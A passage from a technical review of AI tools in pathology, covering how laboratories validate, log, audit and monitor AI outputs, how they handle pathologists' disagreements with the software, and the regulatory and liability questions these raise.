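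Researchers can check forecasts only across groups. If 200 men each have a forecast risk of 10%, about 20 of their cancers should spread, and anything from 12 to 28 would be consistent with chance. Even a true risk of 13% would usually go unnoticed in a group of that size. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* provides some group-level evidence for AIM-MASH, whose continuous scores predicted how long patients with stage 3 or stage 4 fibrosis survived without their disease progressing. This suggests the scores measure something real, but it can't show whether one patient's score was correct.

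A pathologist who distrusts a forecast can check whether the software was given the right slide and PSA level, and whether the patient resembles those in its training data. A problem with any of these is a sound reason to set the forecast aside. A feeling that the tumour looks more dangerous than the forecast implies is a weaker reason, because the pathologist's impression is also a forecast, and usually an untested one.

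### Image checks and refusal to report

When pathologists can't judge an output, the laboratory can at least check the image it came from. Li recommends calibrating scanners regularly with standard colour targets and focus slides, and periodically reviewing images for debris, stitching errors and incomplete scans. These checks matter more for a molecular prediction than for a marked gland. A pathologist can see that a gland is out of focus, but may not know that a slight colour shift has changed a prediction.

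Laboratories can also scan a slide again and see whether the output changes. AIM-NASH gave the same score in 93–96% of comparisons when one site rescanned slides on different days, but in only 85–91% when three sites scanned them. If a score changes with the scanner, the laboratory has reason to doubt it, even if nobody knows the correct score. PathAI got identical scores when it ran the software ten times on the same images, but this doesn't show that the scores were correct, because the software could repeat the same error each time.

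Software can also return no score, as AIM-NASH did for seven slides in the main validation study because the images were blurry. PathAI told EMA in its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) that the tool always returns a score if tissue is present, and that the pathologist must decide whether the sample is adequate. The seven slides are exceptions to the first claim, but such cases are clearly very rare. Pathologists judged many more samples unscorable, so a score from the software does not mean that the slide was good enough.

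A tool could be safer if it withheld more of its low-confidence predictions. Suppose it makes 50 errors in 1,000 predictions, and 30 of them are among the 100 predictions with the lowest confidence. Withholding those 100 would lower the error rate from 5% to 2.2% (20 of 900), but would require 100 more laboratory tests. Patel and colleagues recommend such policies for rare tumours, where training data are scarce. The policies help only if confidence is low when the software is wrong, and a model that was not trained on a rare tumour may make wrong predictions about it with high confidence.

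### Assistants that write reports and answer questions

General-purpose assistants combine a language model with software that analyses images. PathChat, for example, answers typed questions about pathology images, and similar systems can draft reports. Patel and colleagues suggest that models trained on captions as well as images could help with rare tumours, because they can learn from descriptions in the literature when few example slides exist. Mistakes about rare tumours are also the ones that the fewest pathologists would recognise.

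The statements in a drafted report need different kinds of checks. A pathologist can confirm "Grade Group 2" by looking at the tumour, but has to search every slide to confirm "no perineural invasion" (no spread of cancer along a nerve). The draft might also mention a stain that nobody ordered. Pathologists could overlook that error in fluent text, but ordinary software could catch it by comparing the draft with the laboratory's records.

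Small error rates also add up. If a report contains 20 statements and each is independently right 99% of the time, about 18% of reports will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). The pathologist would see 99 correct statements for every wrong one, which encourages skimming. Patel and colleagues cite reports from Ohio State that AI saved 20–25% of pathologists' time on prostate cases, partly by collating measurements automatically. Checking every line of a draft would use up some of the time saved.

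There seems to be very little evidence on how often pathologists catch these errors. Tests of the assistants mostly compare their answers with those of experts, which measures how often the assistant is wrong but not whether a pathologist would notice. In the lung study described earlier, pathologists usually ended up agreeing with the AI's errors, even though they had only a single diagnosis to check. Researchers could plant known errors in drafted reports, including omissions and false negative statements, and count how many of these errors pathologists correct before sign-out. They could also have a second group write its own reports from the same slides, to see how many of the same errors pathologists make without a draft.

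## Recording disagreements and learning from them

Once a pathologist has signed out a report, the laboratory can study a disagreement with the AI only from what its systems stored.

### What a log entry should contain

Someone reading the entry a year later should be able to work out who thought what, and when. Here is an invented entry for a prostate biopsy:

| Field | Example | Why the laboratory needs it |
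|---|---|---|
| Software version | 3.1 | To tell a change in the software from a change in people |
| Scanner and stain batch | Scanner B, batch 114 | To trace errors to a machine or a stain |
| Image quality check | Passed, one fold marked | To find errors caused by poor images |
| AI output | Group 3, core 4 marked | To compare the grade and the location |
| First opinion | Group 2, at 10:42 | To know what the pathologist thought alone |
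| AI output opened | 10:45 | To confirm that the first opinion came first |
| Final diagnosis | Group 2, at 15:10 | To see whether anything changed |
| Reason | AI mistook a fold for pattern 4 | To group similar errors |
| Adjudicator | Second pathologist, shown neither grade | To judge how independent the decision was |
| Later outcome | Group 2 at surgery | To check the diagnosis against more tissue |

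The outcome field needs care, because a removed prostate can contain a higher-grade tumour that the needle never reached.

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* proposes a similar record, with the software version, scanner and staining conditions, image quality, AI output, final diagnosis, and whether and why the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output. It also advises pathologists to record their own interpretation first, but the proposed record omits that interpretation, the times, the adjudicator and the outcome. If an entry shows only that the diagnosis changed, nobody can tell how far the grade moved or in which direction.

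Software could fill in most of these fields, but the pathologist would have to enter the first opinion and the reason. A short menu of common reasons would make that quicker. The log should also include cases in which the pathologist and the AI agreed. Without them, the laboratory can't calculate how often the two disagree or draw a sample of agreed cases to check.

### What laboratories and products keep

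Ordinary laboratory systems record only part of this information. Articulate Pro built its own database, with time stamps and a log of each user's activity. Browning and colleagues report that the three hospitals' routine records had gaps. Only one hospital could supply the time that cases spent with the pathologist, and one did not routinely record second opinions, which a laboratory needs to tell later who settled a dispute.

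*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Geneva University Hospitals built to find *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, on immunohistochemistry slides. The tool analyses about 100 slides a week. It sorts small image patches into suspected, ambiguous and negative groups inside the hospital's usual slide viewer. A pathologist who disagrees can drag a patch into a feedback group and send the correction.

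Correcting a patch takes little effort and records exactly which tissue is in dispute. But a corrected patch does not show what the pathologist would have diagnosed without the AI, or whether the correction affected the report. If nobody corrects a patch, the pathologist may have agreed with the AI or may never have looked at the patch.

Vendors seem to publish little about what their products store when a pathologist disagrees with the AI. Before buying a product, a laboratory should ask whether it can export the original AI output, the version number and the time the pathologist opened the output.

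### What a pattern of errors can reveal

Records of disagreements can show a laboratory whether an AI tool tends to grade too high or too low, which an agreement score can hide. In the prostate study *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, the AI gave the same Grade Group as the reference on 57 of 109 malignant slides, a higher one on 47 and a lower one on five. Its quadratically weighted kappa was still 0.87, because most of the errors were small and the measure ignores their direction. Unweighted kappa, which counts small and large errors equally, was only 0.53.

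The imbalance is even greater than the counts of 47 and five suggest. The AI couldn't have graded the 38 Group 5 slides too high, because Group 5 is the highest grade. It graded 47 of the other 71 slides too high (66%). Of the 105 slides it could have graded too low, it did so on five (5%).

The AI graded all four Group 1 slides and 19 of the 24 Group 2 slides too high. Active surveillance is most often an option for patients in these groups, so a pathologist who accepted the AI's grades could send some of them for unnecessary treatment. A hospital with a higher proportion of low-grade tumours than this study would probably see a higher rate of overgrading.

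A log of disagreements should also record why the AI was wrong, because different errors need different fixes. The AI graded 16 Group 2 slides as Group 3. On seven, it mistook small areas of pattern 3 for pattern 4, and on the other nine it did the same with stain artefacts, folds or air bubbles. Better slide preparation could prevent errors like those nine but would do little about the first seven, which call for more training on borderline glands.

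A bias this strong would show up quickly in a laboratory's log. If the AI were equally likely to grade above or below the pathologist, it would grade higher in at least nine of ten disagreements only about 1% of the time. But the log alone would not show who was wrong, since the laboratory's own pathologists might be grading too low. In this study, the AI graded higher than the two reference specialists and also higher than the majority of 11 other pathologists, so the two specialists' strictness is unlikely to explain the result. A laboratory could make a similar check by sending some disputed cases to pathologists elsewhere.

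### Feedback to pathologists and manufacturers

If the log links a dismissed alert to a later stain, second biopsy or operation, the laboratory can tell the pathologist whether the alert was right. It should be careful about using these results to score pathologists. If a pathologist overruled 20 alerts and two of them proved correct, the true rate of mistaken overrides could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

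A laboratory can also audit the log for groups of errors and decide in advance what should trigger an investigation. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* suggests triggers such as more missed cancers, more large grading errors or repeated image quality failures. Each trigger needs a clear denominator. The study set a limit for false positives of 5% "of the total cases" and reports that the AI exceeded it, at 7.3%. That figure is three of the 41 benign slides, but the same three slides are only 2% of all 150, which is within the limit.

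Some errors are too rare for one laboratory to recognise as a pattern. If a tool misses the same unusual type of tumour once a year in each of 50 laboratories, only the manufacturer or a regulator is likely to connect the cases, and only if the laboratories report them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that users typically report few of the adverse events involving medical devices. A manufacturer that receives few complaints therefore can't conclude that its tool makes few errors. A useful report would include the software version, scanner, image, the tool's output, the pathologist's opinion and the evidence that settled the dispute.

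### Detecting a change after a new scanner or stain

An AI tool can become less accurate after installation even if nobody changes the software. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* lists causes of this drift, such as new scanner settings, changes in tissue preparation or staining, and a different mix of diseases. Developers train newer tools called foundation models on large collections of slides and then adapt them to particular tasks. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that these models' results still varied with the scanner.

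Janowczyk and colleagues point out that software fixed at one version should not drift by itself. If its results change, the staining, scanning or data handling has probably changed, and the laboratory should try to correct that before anyone alters the model. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) recommends measuring the colour and intensity of a laboratory's stains over time and establishing the range in which the model works reliably. Staff can then restain or rescan slides that fall outside that range.

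#### Comparing scanners directly

When a laboratory buys a new scanner, it can scan the same slides on the old and new machines and compare the AI's outputs. The tissue is identical, so any difference comes from the scanning. Geneva treats a new scanner model as a major change that requires comprehensive revalidation. For a replacement of the same model, it accepts a smaller comparison of colours and outputs.

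The Digital Pathology Association takes a less demanding view. In *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, Allerton (2026) interviewed Nathan Silberman, lead author on the association's recommendations. He says laboratories should validate the scanner and the AI separately so that they can tell which one caused an error, but that a study of agreement between scanners can replace full revalidation on each one. Such a study is cheaper and would catch most scanner problems, but would miss errors that the AI makes on both scans. The laboratory therefore still needs good evidence that the AI is accurate on the first scanner.

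The number of slides matters in either approach. Geneva also checks four representative slides per scanner model every quarter. If a fault spoiled the output on 10% of slides, all four would look normal about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so a check of this size can catch a gross failure but would probably miss a moderate one.

#### Watching for gradual change

Geneva therefore also uses software to track image quality, the tool's scores and the ratio of positive to negative results. This automatic monitoring does not require a pathologist to establish the right diagnosis.

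A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) can detect a small, lasting change sooner than checking each week's figure separately. Suppose a laboratory scans 400 slides a week and the AI normally flags 20% of them, give or take about two percentage points. The chart keeps a running total. Each week it adds the amount by which the share exceeds 21%, or subtracts the shortfall, but the total never goes below zero. An alarm is raised when the total passes 10 points. If a new stain increases the share to 24%, the total grows by about three points a week and triggers the alarm in about the fourth week. A rule that waited for a single week above 26% would take about six weeks on average. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes using CUSUM in radiology, where it found few changes in the AI's outputs.

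An alarm shows that the outputs have changed, but they may still be correct. For example, a new clinic might be sending the laboratory more samples from patients with cancer. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a change in the images can also be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) used lymph-node images from five hospitals with three types of scanner, and treated changes in the images and changes in the outputs as complementary signals. After either kind of alarm, pathologists would still have to check some cases to find out whether accuracy had fallen.

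### Whether deployed tools learn from overrides

Overruling a deployed tool does not usually seem to change how it handles the next case. In Articulate Pro, all three hospitals used the same versions of Paige Prostate, with no tuning to local slides. The European approval of AIM-NASH for liver trials likewise covers only a locked version.

Geneva retrained the tool using pathologists' corrections before validating it for routine use. Pathologists rated their confidence in a trial version at 2.5 out of 3, short of the target of 2.7, largely because of false positives. Filtering out artefacts raised the score only to 2.6. The developers then retrained the model with patches that pathologists had flagged, and the score reached 2.93. Specificity on individual patches rose from 88% to 94%, while sensitivity stayed at 93%.

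The gain in specificity may be overstated. Janowczyk and colleagues list 630 patches as additions for retraining, but elsewhere write that 630 extra patches went into the validation set. If these are the same patches, the developers partly tested the model on images used to train it. The improvement in pathologists' confidence is better evidence, because it came from two weeks of routine cases.

After validation, Geneva keeps the version fixed, and any change to the model requires new tests. Pathologists correct the model's errors every day, but they sometimes override correct advice too. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented cases, pathologist A overruled wrong advice 35 times and correct advice 40 times. A model trained on all 75 overrides would receive more wrong answers than right ones.

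Retraining is safer when it uses only errors that further evidence has confirmed. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* proposes collecting hard negatives (here, tissue that the AI wrongly marked as high-grade tumour) and showing them to the model more often during training. Too many could make the model less sensitive to real tumours, so the study calls for careful annotation and independent validation of each update.

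Keeping a model fixed can also hurt its performance. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in which a model updated in response to drift outperformed a fixed one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study was not about pathology, and it supports updating a model when a problem is detected, not after every override.

#### Predetermined change control plans

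In the United States, a manufacturer may need new FDA clearance before it makes a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve certain changes in advance. The manufacturer describes each planned change and how it will test the change and manage the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Such a plan does not necessarily allow a model to learn. Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026) reports that Proscia, which makes a platform for viewing slides, received clearance in August 2026 with a plan that lets the company add support for other FDA-cleared scanners, image formats and displays. The plan does not cover retraining a diagnostic model.

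A plan for retraining could specify which data the manufacturer may use and what accuracy each new version must reach. Laboratories would still need to test the new version on their own slides. Logged disagreements are useful for this, but the test should also include cases that the old version got right, since fixing one error can introduce another. A laboratory that sends its disagreements to the manufacturer for training should keep some back for the test. Otherwise the new version may do well only because it was trained on the same cases.

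### Why reviewing only disagreements overstates accuracy

It seems efficient for a laboratory to review only the cases in which the pathologist and the AI disagree. But this leaves out every cancer that both of them missed. Suppose a laboratory receives 200 cancers in a year:

| | AI finds the cancer | AI misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist finds the cancer | 170 | 5 |
| Pathologist misses it | 15 | 10 |

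The laboratory reviews the 20 disagreements and settles all of them correctly. It now knows of 190 cancers, of which the AI found 185, or 97.4%. But the AI and the pathologist both missed another ten cancers, which the log records as agreed benign cases, so nobody reviews them. The AI's true sensitivity is 185 of 200, or 92.5%. The pathologist's sensitivity is also overstated, at 92.1% (175 of 190) instead of 87.5% (175 of 200).

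More data would not help, because a log with ten times as many cases and the same error rates would still give 97.4%. Maccabi's sensitivity figure for its live breast system has the same weakness.

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) uses the term discrepant resolution for resolving only the cases where two readers disagree. According to the guidance, the agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity with this method, even if the disagreements are resolved with the best available test. The method can show which reader is right more often, but not by how much. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased.

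The laboratory also cannot work out the number of shared misses from the other figures in the table. If the AI and the pathologist missed cancers independently, the expected number missed by both would be 5 × 15 / 170, or about 0.4, but the actual number is ten. Small or unusual tumours are hard for both to detect, and an AI trained on pathologists' reports may have learned to miss the tumours that pathologists miss.

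#### Checking a random sample of agreed cases

The laboratory can correct this by also checking a random sample of the agreed cases. Suppose the pathologist and the AI agreed that 1,600 cases were benign, including the ten cancers they both missed. The laboratory checks 400 of these cases with deeper cuts and immunohistochemistry and finds three cancers. Because it checked one case in four, it multiplies the three by four and estimates 12 shared misses. Adding these to the 190 known cancers gives 202, of which the AI detected 185, a sensitivity of 91.6%. Adding only the three cancers found would give 95.9%, which is still too high.

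The estimate's 95% confidence interval is wide, from about four to 32 shared misses, or a sensitivity of about 83% to 95%. It still excludes the log's figure of 97.4%. A larger audit, or several years of small ones, would narrow the interval.

Pathologists should not choose the sample themselves, because they would probably pick cases that already looked doubtful. The laboratory also needs to check some cases that both the pathologist and the AI tool called cancer. Otherwise it will miss benign tissue that both misclassified as cancer, and will therefore overestimate specificity.

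### When the AI has influenced the final diagnosis

Even a complete log can be misleading if the laboratory measures the AI against reports that pathologists wrote after seeing its output, as Articulate Pro did. The FDA warns in its guidance that a reference standard will probably favour the test under study if it incorporates that test's results.

The problem is harder to notice when agreement rises over time. Suppose a laboratory reads 1,000 cases each year for benign tissue or cancer, and pathologists record a first opinion before they see the AI's output:

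| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First opinion agrees with the AI | 900 | 900 |
| Pathologist switches to the AI's answer | 30 | 70 |
| Final report agrees with the AI | 930 | 970 |

If the laboratory had kept only the final reports, the AI's accuracy would appear to have risen from 93% to 97%. But the log lists the same software version in both years. If the patients and slides were also similar, the AI cannot have improved, and the apparent rise came from pathologists becoming more willing to follow it.

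The pathologists may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking its answers. To find out, the laboratory would need to check the switched cases with stains or blinded review. Suppose 25 of the 30 switches were right in the first year and 45 of the 70 in the second. The 40 extra switches would then include 20 corrections and 20 new errors, so the final reports would be no more accurate even though agreement with the AI rose by four percentage points.

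Using AI can also change pathologists' first opinions. Pathologists who have seen thousands of AI marks may start to read slides as the AI does, or search less carefully because they expect it to catch what they miss. Their first opinions would then agree with the AI more often, and a comparison of first and final diagnoses would not reveal the change. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* recommends periodically reassessing both the model and people's unaided performance. A laboratory could test both on slides whose diagnoses it had confirmed without the AI, using different slides each time so that nobody remembered the answers. If pathologists' unaided accuracy fell while their agreement with the AI rose, they would probably be adopting its mistakes.

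## Safety rules and legal responsibility

A regulator that authorises an AI tool decides whether the evidence supports a particular use, but does not check how each laboratory connects the tool to its records, which scanner makes the images, or whether pathologists follow the instructions. In an interview, Allerton reports that many hospitals deploy AI without confirming that anyone has validated it for their scanners, and Silberman adds that clinicians sometimes use tools beyond their validated purpose. In the United States, FDA authorisation limits what a manufacturer may market, but doctors may generally use a device in other ways.

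### A safety case for one hospital

In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap for one of the Articulate Pro hospitals. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given place. British defence, nuclear and railway projects must have one. Two of the paper's seven authors worked for Paige.

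#### Mapping the workflow

The team first mapped the path of a biopsy from the patient to the signed report. The software analyses the H&E slides, and the pathologist can click an "AI button" to see the result. The grading module runs only on slides that the detection module has flagged, so a cancer that the detection module misses gets no AI grade.

A second map showed how the data moved. The hospital did not want Paige's software to receive patients' identities, so the hospital's systems removed them from each image and matched the result to the patient afterwards. A result could therefore return to the wrong patient, a risk the developer could hardly have found in its own tests. The hospital's IT specialists reduced this risk by creating a unique link to each patient's results. The three hospitals in the study each connected the software differently (one uploaded a daily batch of images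 to the cloud), so each had its own version of this problem.

#### Eight hazards

At each step, the team asked what would happen if the output was missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They found eight hazards and rated the likelihood and severity of each:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancerous slide called benign | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Benign slide called suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
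| Slide correctly flagged, but the marked focus is benign | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Tissue map covers only part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Tissue map covers the tumour and benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Tissue map covers only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Late or missing output | Low | Negligible | Minor |

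The likelihood rating for false flags looks too low. The team defined "low" as rare or remote and "medium" as possible but not frequent. In the Brazilian study, Paige Prostate flagged about 7% of benign specimens, which seems closer to "medium". On the team's scale, a medium likelihood of significant harm is a major risk, which a hospital must mitigate.

Jia and colleagues write that they rated how often the software makes the error, not how often the error harms someone. The team therefore can't defend the likelihood rating by arguing that a false flag causes serious harm only if the pathologist agrees with it, which is much less common. The severity rating is for cases where the pathologist is misled, so the two ratings describe different events.

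The hazard about Gleason scores is a disagreement between the software and the pathologist. The team called such scores "discrepant" instead of "wrong" because more than one grade may be reasonable. In one case, the software graded a slide 4+4 (Grade Group 4), but the pathologist reported 3+4 (Grade Group 2) because most of the glands were separate and well formed. The listed controls are testing the model, training pathologists and instructing them to make the final decision. They do not include a second opinion, although Articulate Pro's second-read phase required adjudication for many such differences.

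#### A misplaced focus

The team then used a bow-tie diagram, which has the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and controls on the right limit the damage. In the paper's example, the software correctly flags a slide but marks a benign spot as the focus. The cause is a model error, which testing should make rarer. The consequence is a missed tumour, and the controls against it include training, the pathologist and the tissue map, which shows all the suspicious areas rather than just one.

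This hazard led to a wrong diagnosis in an earlier study of stored slides. A pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer and then opened the AI output. The software had also called the slide cancerous, but it had marked benign tissue, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. The pathologist may have examined the marked spot, seen that it was harmless and concluded that the whole slide was too. An alert rule that compared only the two diagnoses would not have detected a disagreement until after the change.

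The software in that study had no tissue map. In one patient's slide from the English deployment, the focus was also on benign tissue, but the map covered the 0.6 mm tumour along with some benign areas. Paige added the map to the version sold in Britain and Europe, but the FDA-authorised version did not have it.

Jia and colleagues rated the severity of this hazard as negligible because pathologists in the deployment had still found the cancer. That rating seems too low, given that a pathologist had already abandoned a correct diagnosis. A rating of "significant" would have raised the overall risk from minor to moderate, and the hospital would have had to add controls or justify doing without them. Jia and colleagues accept that the severity would need revising if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the tissue, but the study did not measure whether they were still searching.

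The analysis relies on the pathologist to control nearly every hazard, but the team had no data on how often that control fails. They left over-reliance and under-reliance on AI to future work. They suggest that the AI button encourages independent judgement because the output stays hidden until the pathologist clicks it, but a pathologist can do so before looking at the slide.

#### The safety argument

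The last step arranges the claims in a tree. The top claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the software. Below it are claims about missed cancers, false flags, partly incorrect outputs and late outputs, and below those are claims about particular causes and controls. Test results and hospital records should support the claims at the lowest level.

In the published version, the five lowest-level claims still lack that evidence, which the hospital's own evaluation and safety teams are supposed to supply. The paper is therefore a useful template, but it does not show that this deployment was safe. Jia and colleagues want regulators to add a second approval stage covering the place of use. That would address the problem directly, but regulators would have to assess deployments, which far outnumber products.

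### What the rules require

Rules for devices, laboratories and AI mostly assume that a qualified person makes the diagnosis. They are much less specific about what should happen when that person disagrees with the software.

| Rule or guidance | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation of Paige Prostate | The pathologist diagnoses first and looks again if the software flags a slide called benign | Whether anyone else reviews a rejected flag |
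| US laboratory regulations | The person who made the diagnosis authorises the report | How that person should treat AI output |
| College of American Pathologists checklist, 2025 changes | Monitoring of digital pathology systems | How to settle a disagreement with AI |
| NHS clinical safety standard DCB0160 | A safety case for the deployment | Which controls to use for disagreements |
| ISO 15189 | Competent staff and a working quality system | Who settles a disagreement with AI |
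| EU AI Act | Trained overseers who can override the output | When they should override it, and who reviews their decision |

#### The United States

Federal laboratory regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments require the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis to authorise an electronically signed report. An AI tool therefore cannot sign out a biopsy. The regulations have no special procedure for a pathologist who disagrees with an AI tool.

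States can add their own requirements. Since February, New York's laboratory standards have required laboratories to validate whole-slide imaging and have the laboratory director approve the validation (Wadsworth Center, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). The images must include all the tissue that would be visible on the glass slide. According to the accompanying guidance, algorithms used to aid diagnosis may need FDA approval.

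The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories against detailed checklists, revised the digital pathology section in December 2025, partly to keep up with AI (Newitt, 2026). CAP's *Essential checklist updates for laboratory accreditation* (2025) explains that laboratories must now include digital pathology in their quality management and monitor items such as system availability, scanning failures and differences between glass and digital readings. These measures test the scanner and the network, so a laboratory could track all three without knowing how often its pathologists overrule the AI.

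#### England

NHS organisations have to produce a safety case under DCB0160, the standard for deploying health IT systems. Laboratories can also seek accreditation from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service under ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories. In Articulate Pro, the software had to pass internal validation and then departmental and hospital-wide review before use. Accreditation was a later aim.

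These standards apply to many kinds of technology, so each hospital has to work out what they mean for a disputed diagnosis. The Royal College of Pathologists would be the most natural source of more specific advice. Jia and colleagues describe a position statement in which the College announced plans for detailed guidance on evaluating, deploying and auditing AI. In March 2026, the College was still surveying members about their use of AI.

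#### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating disagreement between AI tools and pathologists. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 12 requires that the systems be able to log events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers, in this case laboratories, to follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

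A laboratory could meet these requirements by having a single trained pathologist accept or reject every output. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain kinds of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. It also does not require the log to contain the pathologist's unaided opinion, so a complete log might not show that the pathologist and the tool disagreed. A pathologist who knows about automation bias may still follow wrong advice from the tool.

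### When the EU rules apply

The strictest of these duties do not yet apply to pathology tools. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them but left Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged. The dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's AI literacy, reworded in July 2026 |
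| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including diagnostic devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

So far, only the literacy duty affects laboratories. They must take steps to help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training pathologists on a tool's typical mistakes, as Jia and colleagues recommend, would be a sensible way to comply.

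A tool in use before August 2028 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. A private laboratory could therefore use an unchanged tool indefinitely without meeting those rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design has not changed, which probably includes those sold to many public hospitals. The exemption for older tools also gives manufacturers a reason to delay major improvements.

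The Commission can also limit some duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which. This power covers Articles 12 and 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission could relieve manufacturers of some duties while leaving laboratories' duties unchanged.

Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a bigger change that the Commission has proposed, moving medical devices and diagnostics to another part of the Act's list of regulated products. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that part, and Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not. Device law would then be the only source of oversight duties for these products. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, notes that the July law did not move diagnostics, so the Act's requirements still apply to them directly.

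The European Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent testing, but the concern is reasonable. A laboratory's duty to assign competent people to oversee AI tools could disappear unless lawmakers write it into the device rules.

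### Who may be liable

A laboratory can follow all of these rules and still face a claim from a patient. The law varies between countries, but in a negligence claim the patient generally must show that the pathologist fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused harm. A wrong diagnosis is not enough on its own. English courts ask whether a responsible body of pathologists would have supported the decision and whether that support is logical. American courts also rely heavily on expert witnesses.

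If a pathologist follows a wrong AI output, liability depends mainly on whether a competent pathologist would have noticed the error on the slide or ordered a stain. Having relied on the software is a weak defence when its instructions leave the final decision to the pathologist. If the pathologist overrules a correct output, a court will probably ask what the reason was and whether the pathologist checked it.

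A pathologist's liability for disagreeing with the AI depends largely on whether the question had a checkable answer. Dismissing a flagged focus without ordering an available stain may be hard to defend, but reporting Group 2 when the AI gives Group 3 is easier to defend if experts are split between those grades. The patient also has to show that the error mattered. If the pathologist dismissed a tiny low-grade focus but had already diagnosed a higher-grade tumour in another core, the treatment would probably have been the same.

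Hospitals are usually legally responsible for the negligence of their employees. A hospital may also be at fault itself if it connected the software badly, did not train staff or ignored a known problem. For example, a pathologist might have had no way to notice that a result was attached to the wrong patient.

The manufacturer may be liable for a defective product or inadequate warnings, although it can point out that a pathologist was supposed to check the output. The EU's new Product Liability Directive could make such claims easier. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

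### What mock jurors decided

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how jurors might react in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and whose patient had sued. The researchers varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. These are the approximate shares who sided with the patient:

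| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and how often its positive results are wrong | 49% | 73% |

Participants' judgments were less favorable to a radiologist who overruled a correct AI than to one who used no AI, by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the lung cancer case. Agreeing with a wrong AI helped the radiologist by only six points and one point, respectively, which could easily be due to chance. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed the penalty for overruling it in the brain bleed case but made no clear difference in the lung cancer case.

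The AI tool's error rate matters because jurors in a trial over a missed cancer hear only about the alert that the pathologist wrongly dismissed. The pathologist might also have rightly dismissed dozens of false alerts, but the jurors would not know that.

The participants read short summaries online. They did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, both of which could change a verdict. The radiologist had missed something in every version, so the experiment cannot show how jurors would judge a radiologist who wrongly diagnosed cancer because the AI had marked it.

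Pathologists can often order a stain or cut deeper sections, so jurors might expect more from them than from a radiologist with a single scan. The tissue also remains available for experts to re-examine. In a dispute about a Gleason grade, there may be no obvious miss for jurors to react to. In England, judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury, so the experiment is a poor guide to the result there.

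### Whether liability pushes pathologists to agree with AI

The radiology results suggest that a pathologist who rejects an AI finding takes a legal risk, while one who accepts it mostly does not. Stored AI output increases that risk because, if the pathologist misses a tumour, the patient's lawyer can show that the software had marked the spot. Without that record, the miss may look like an ordinary human error. A cautious pathologist might therefore report a doubtful focus as cancer to avoid having to explain a rejected flag.

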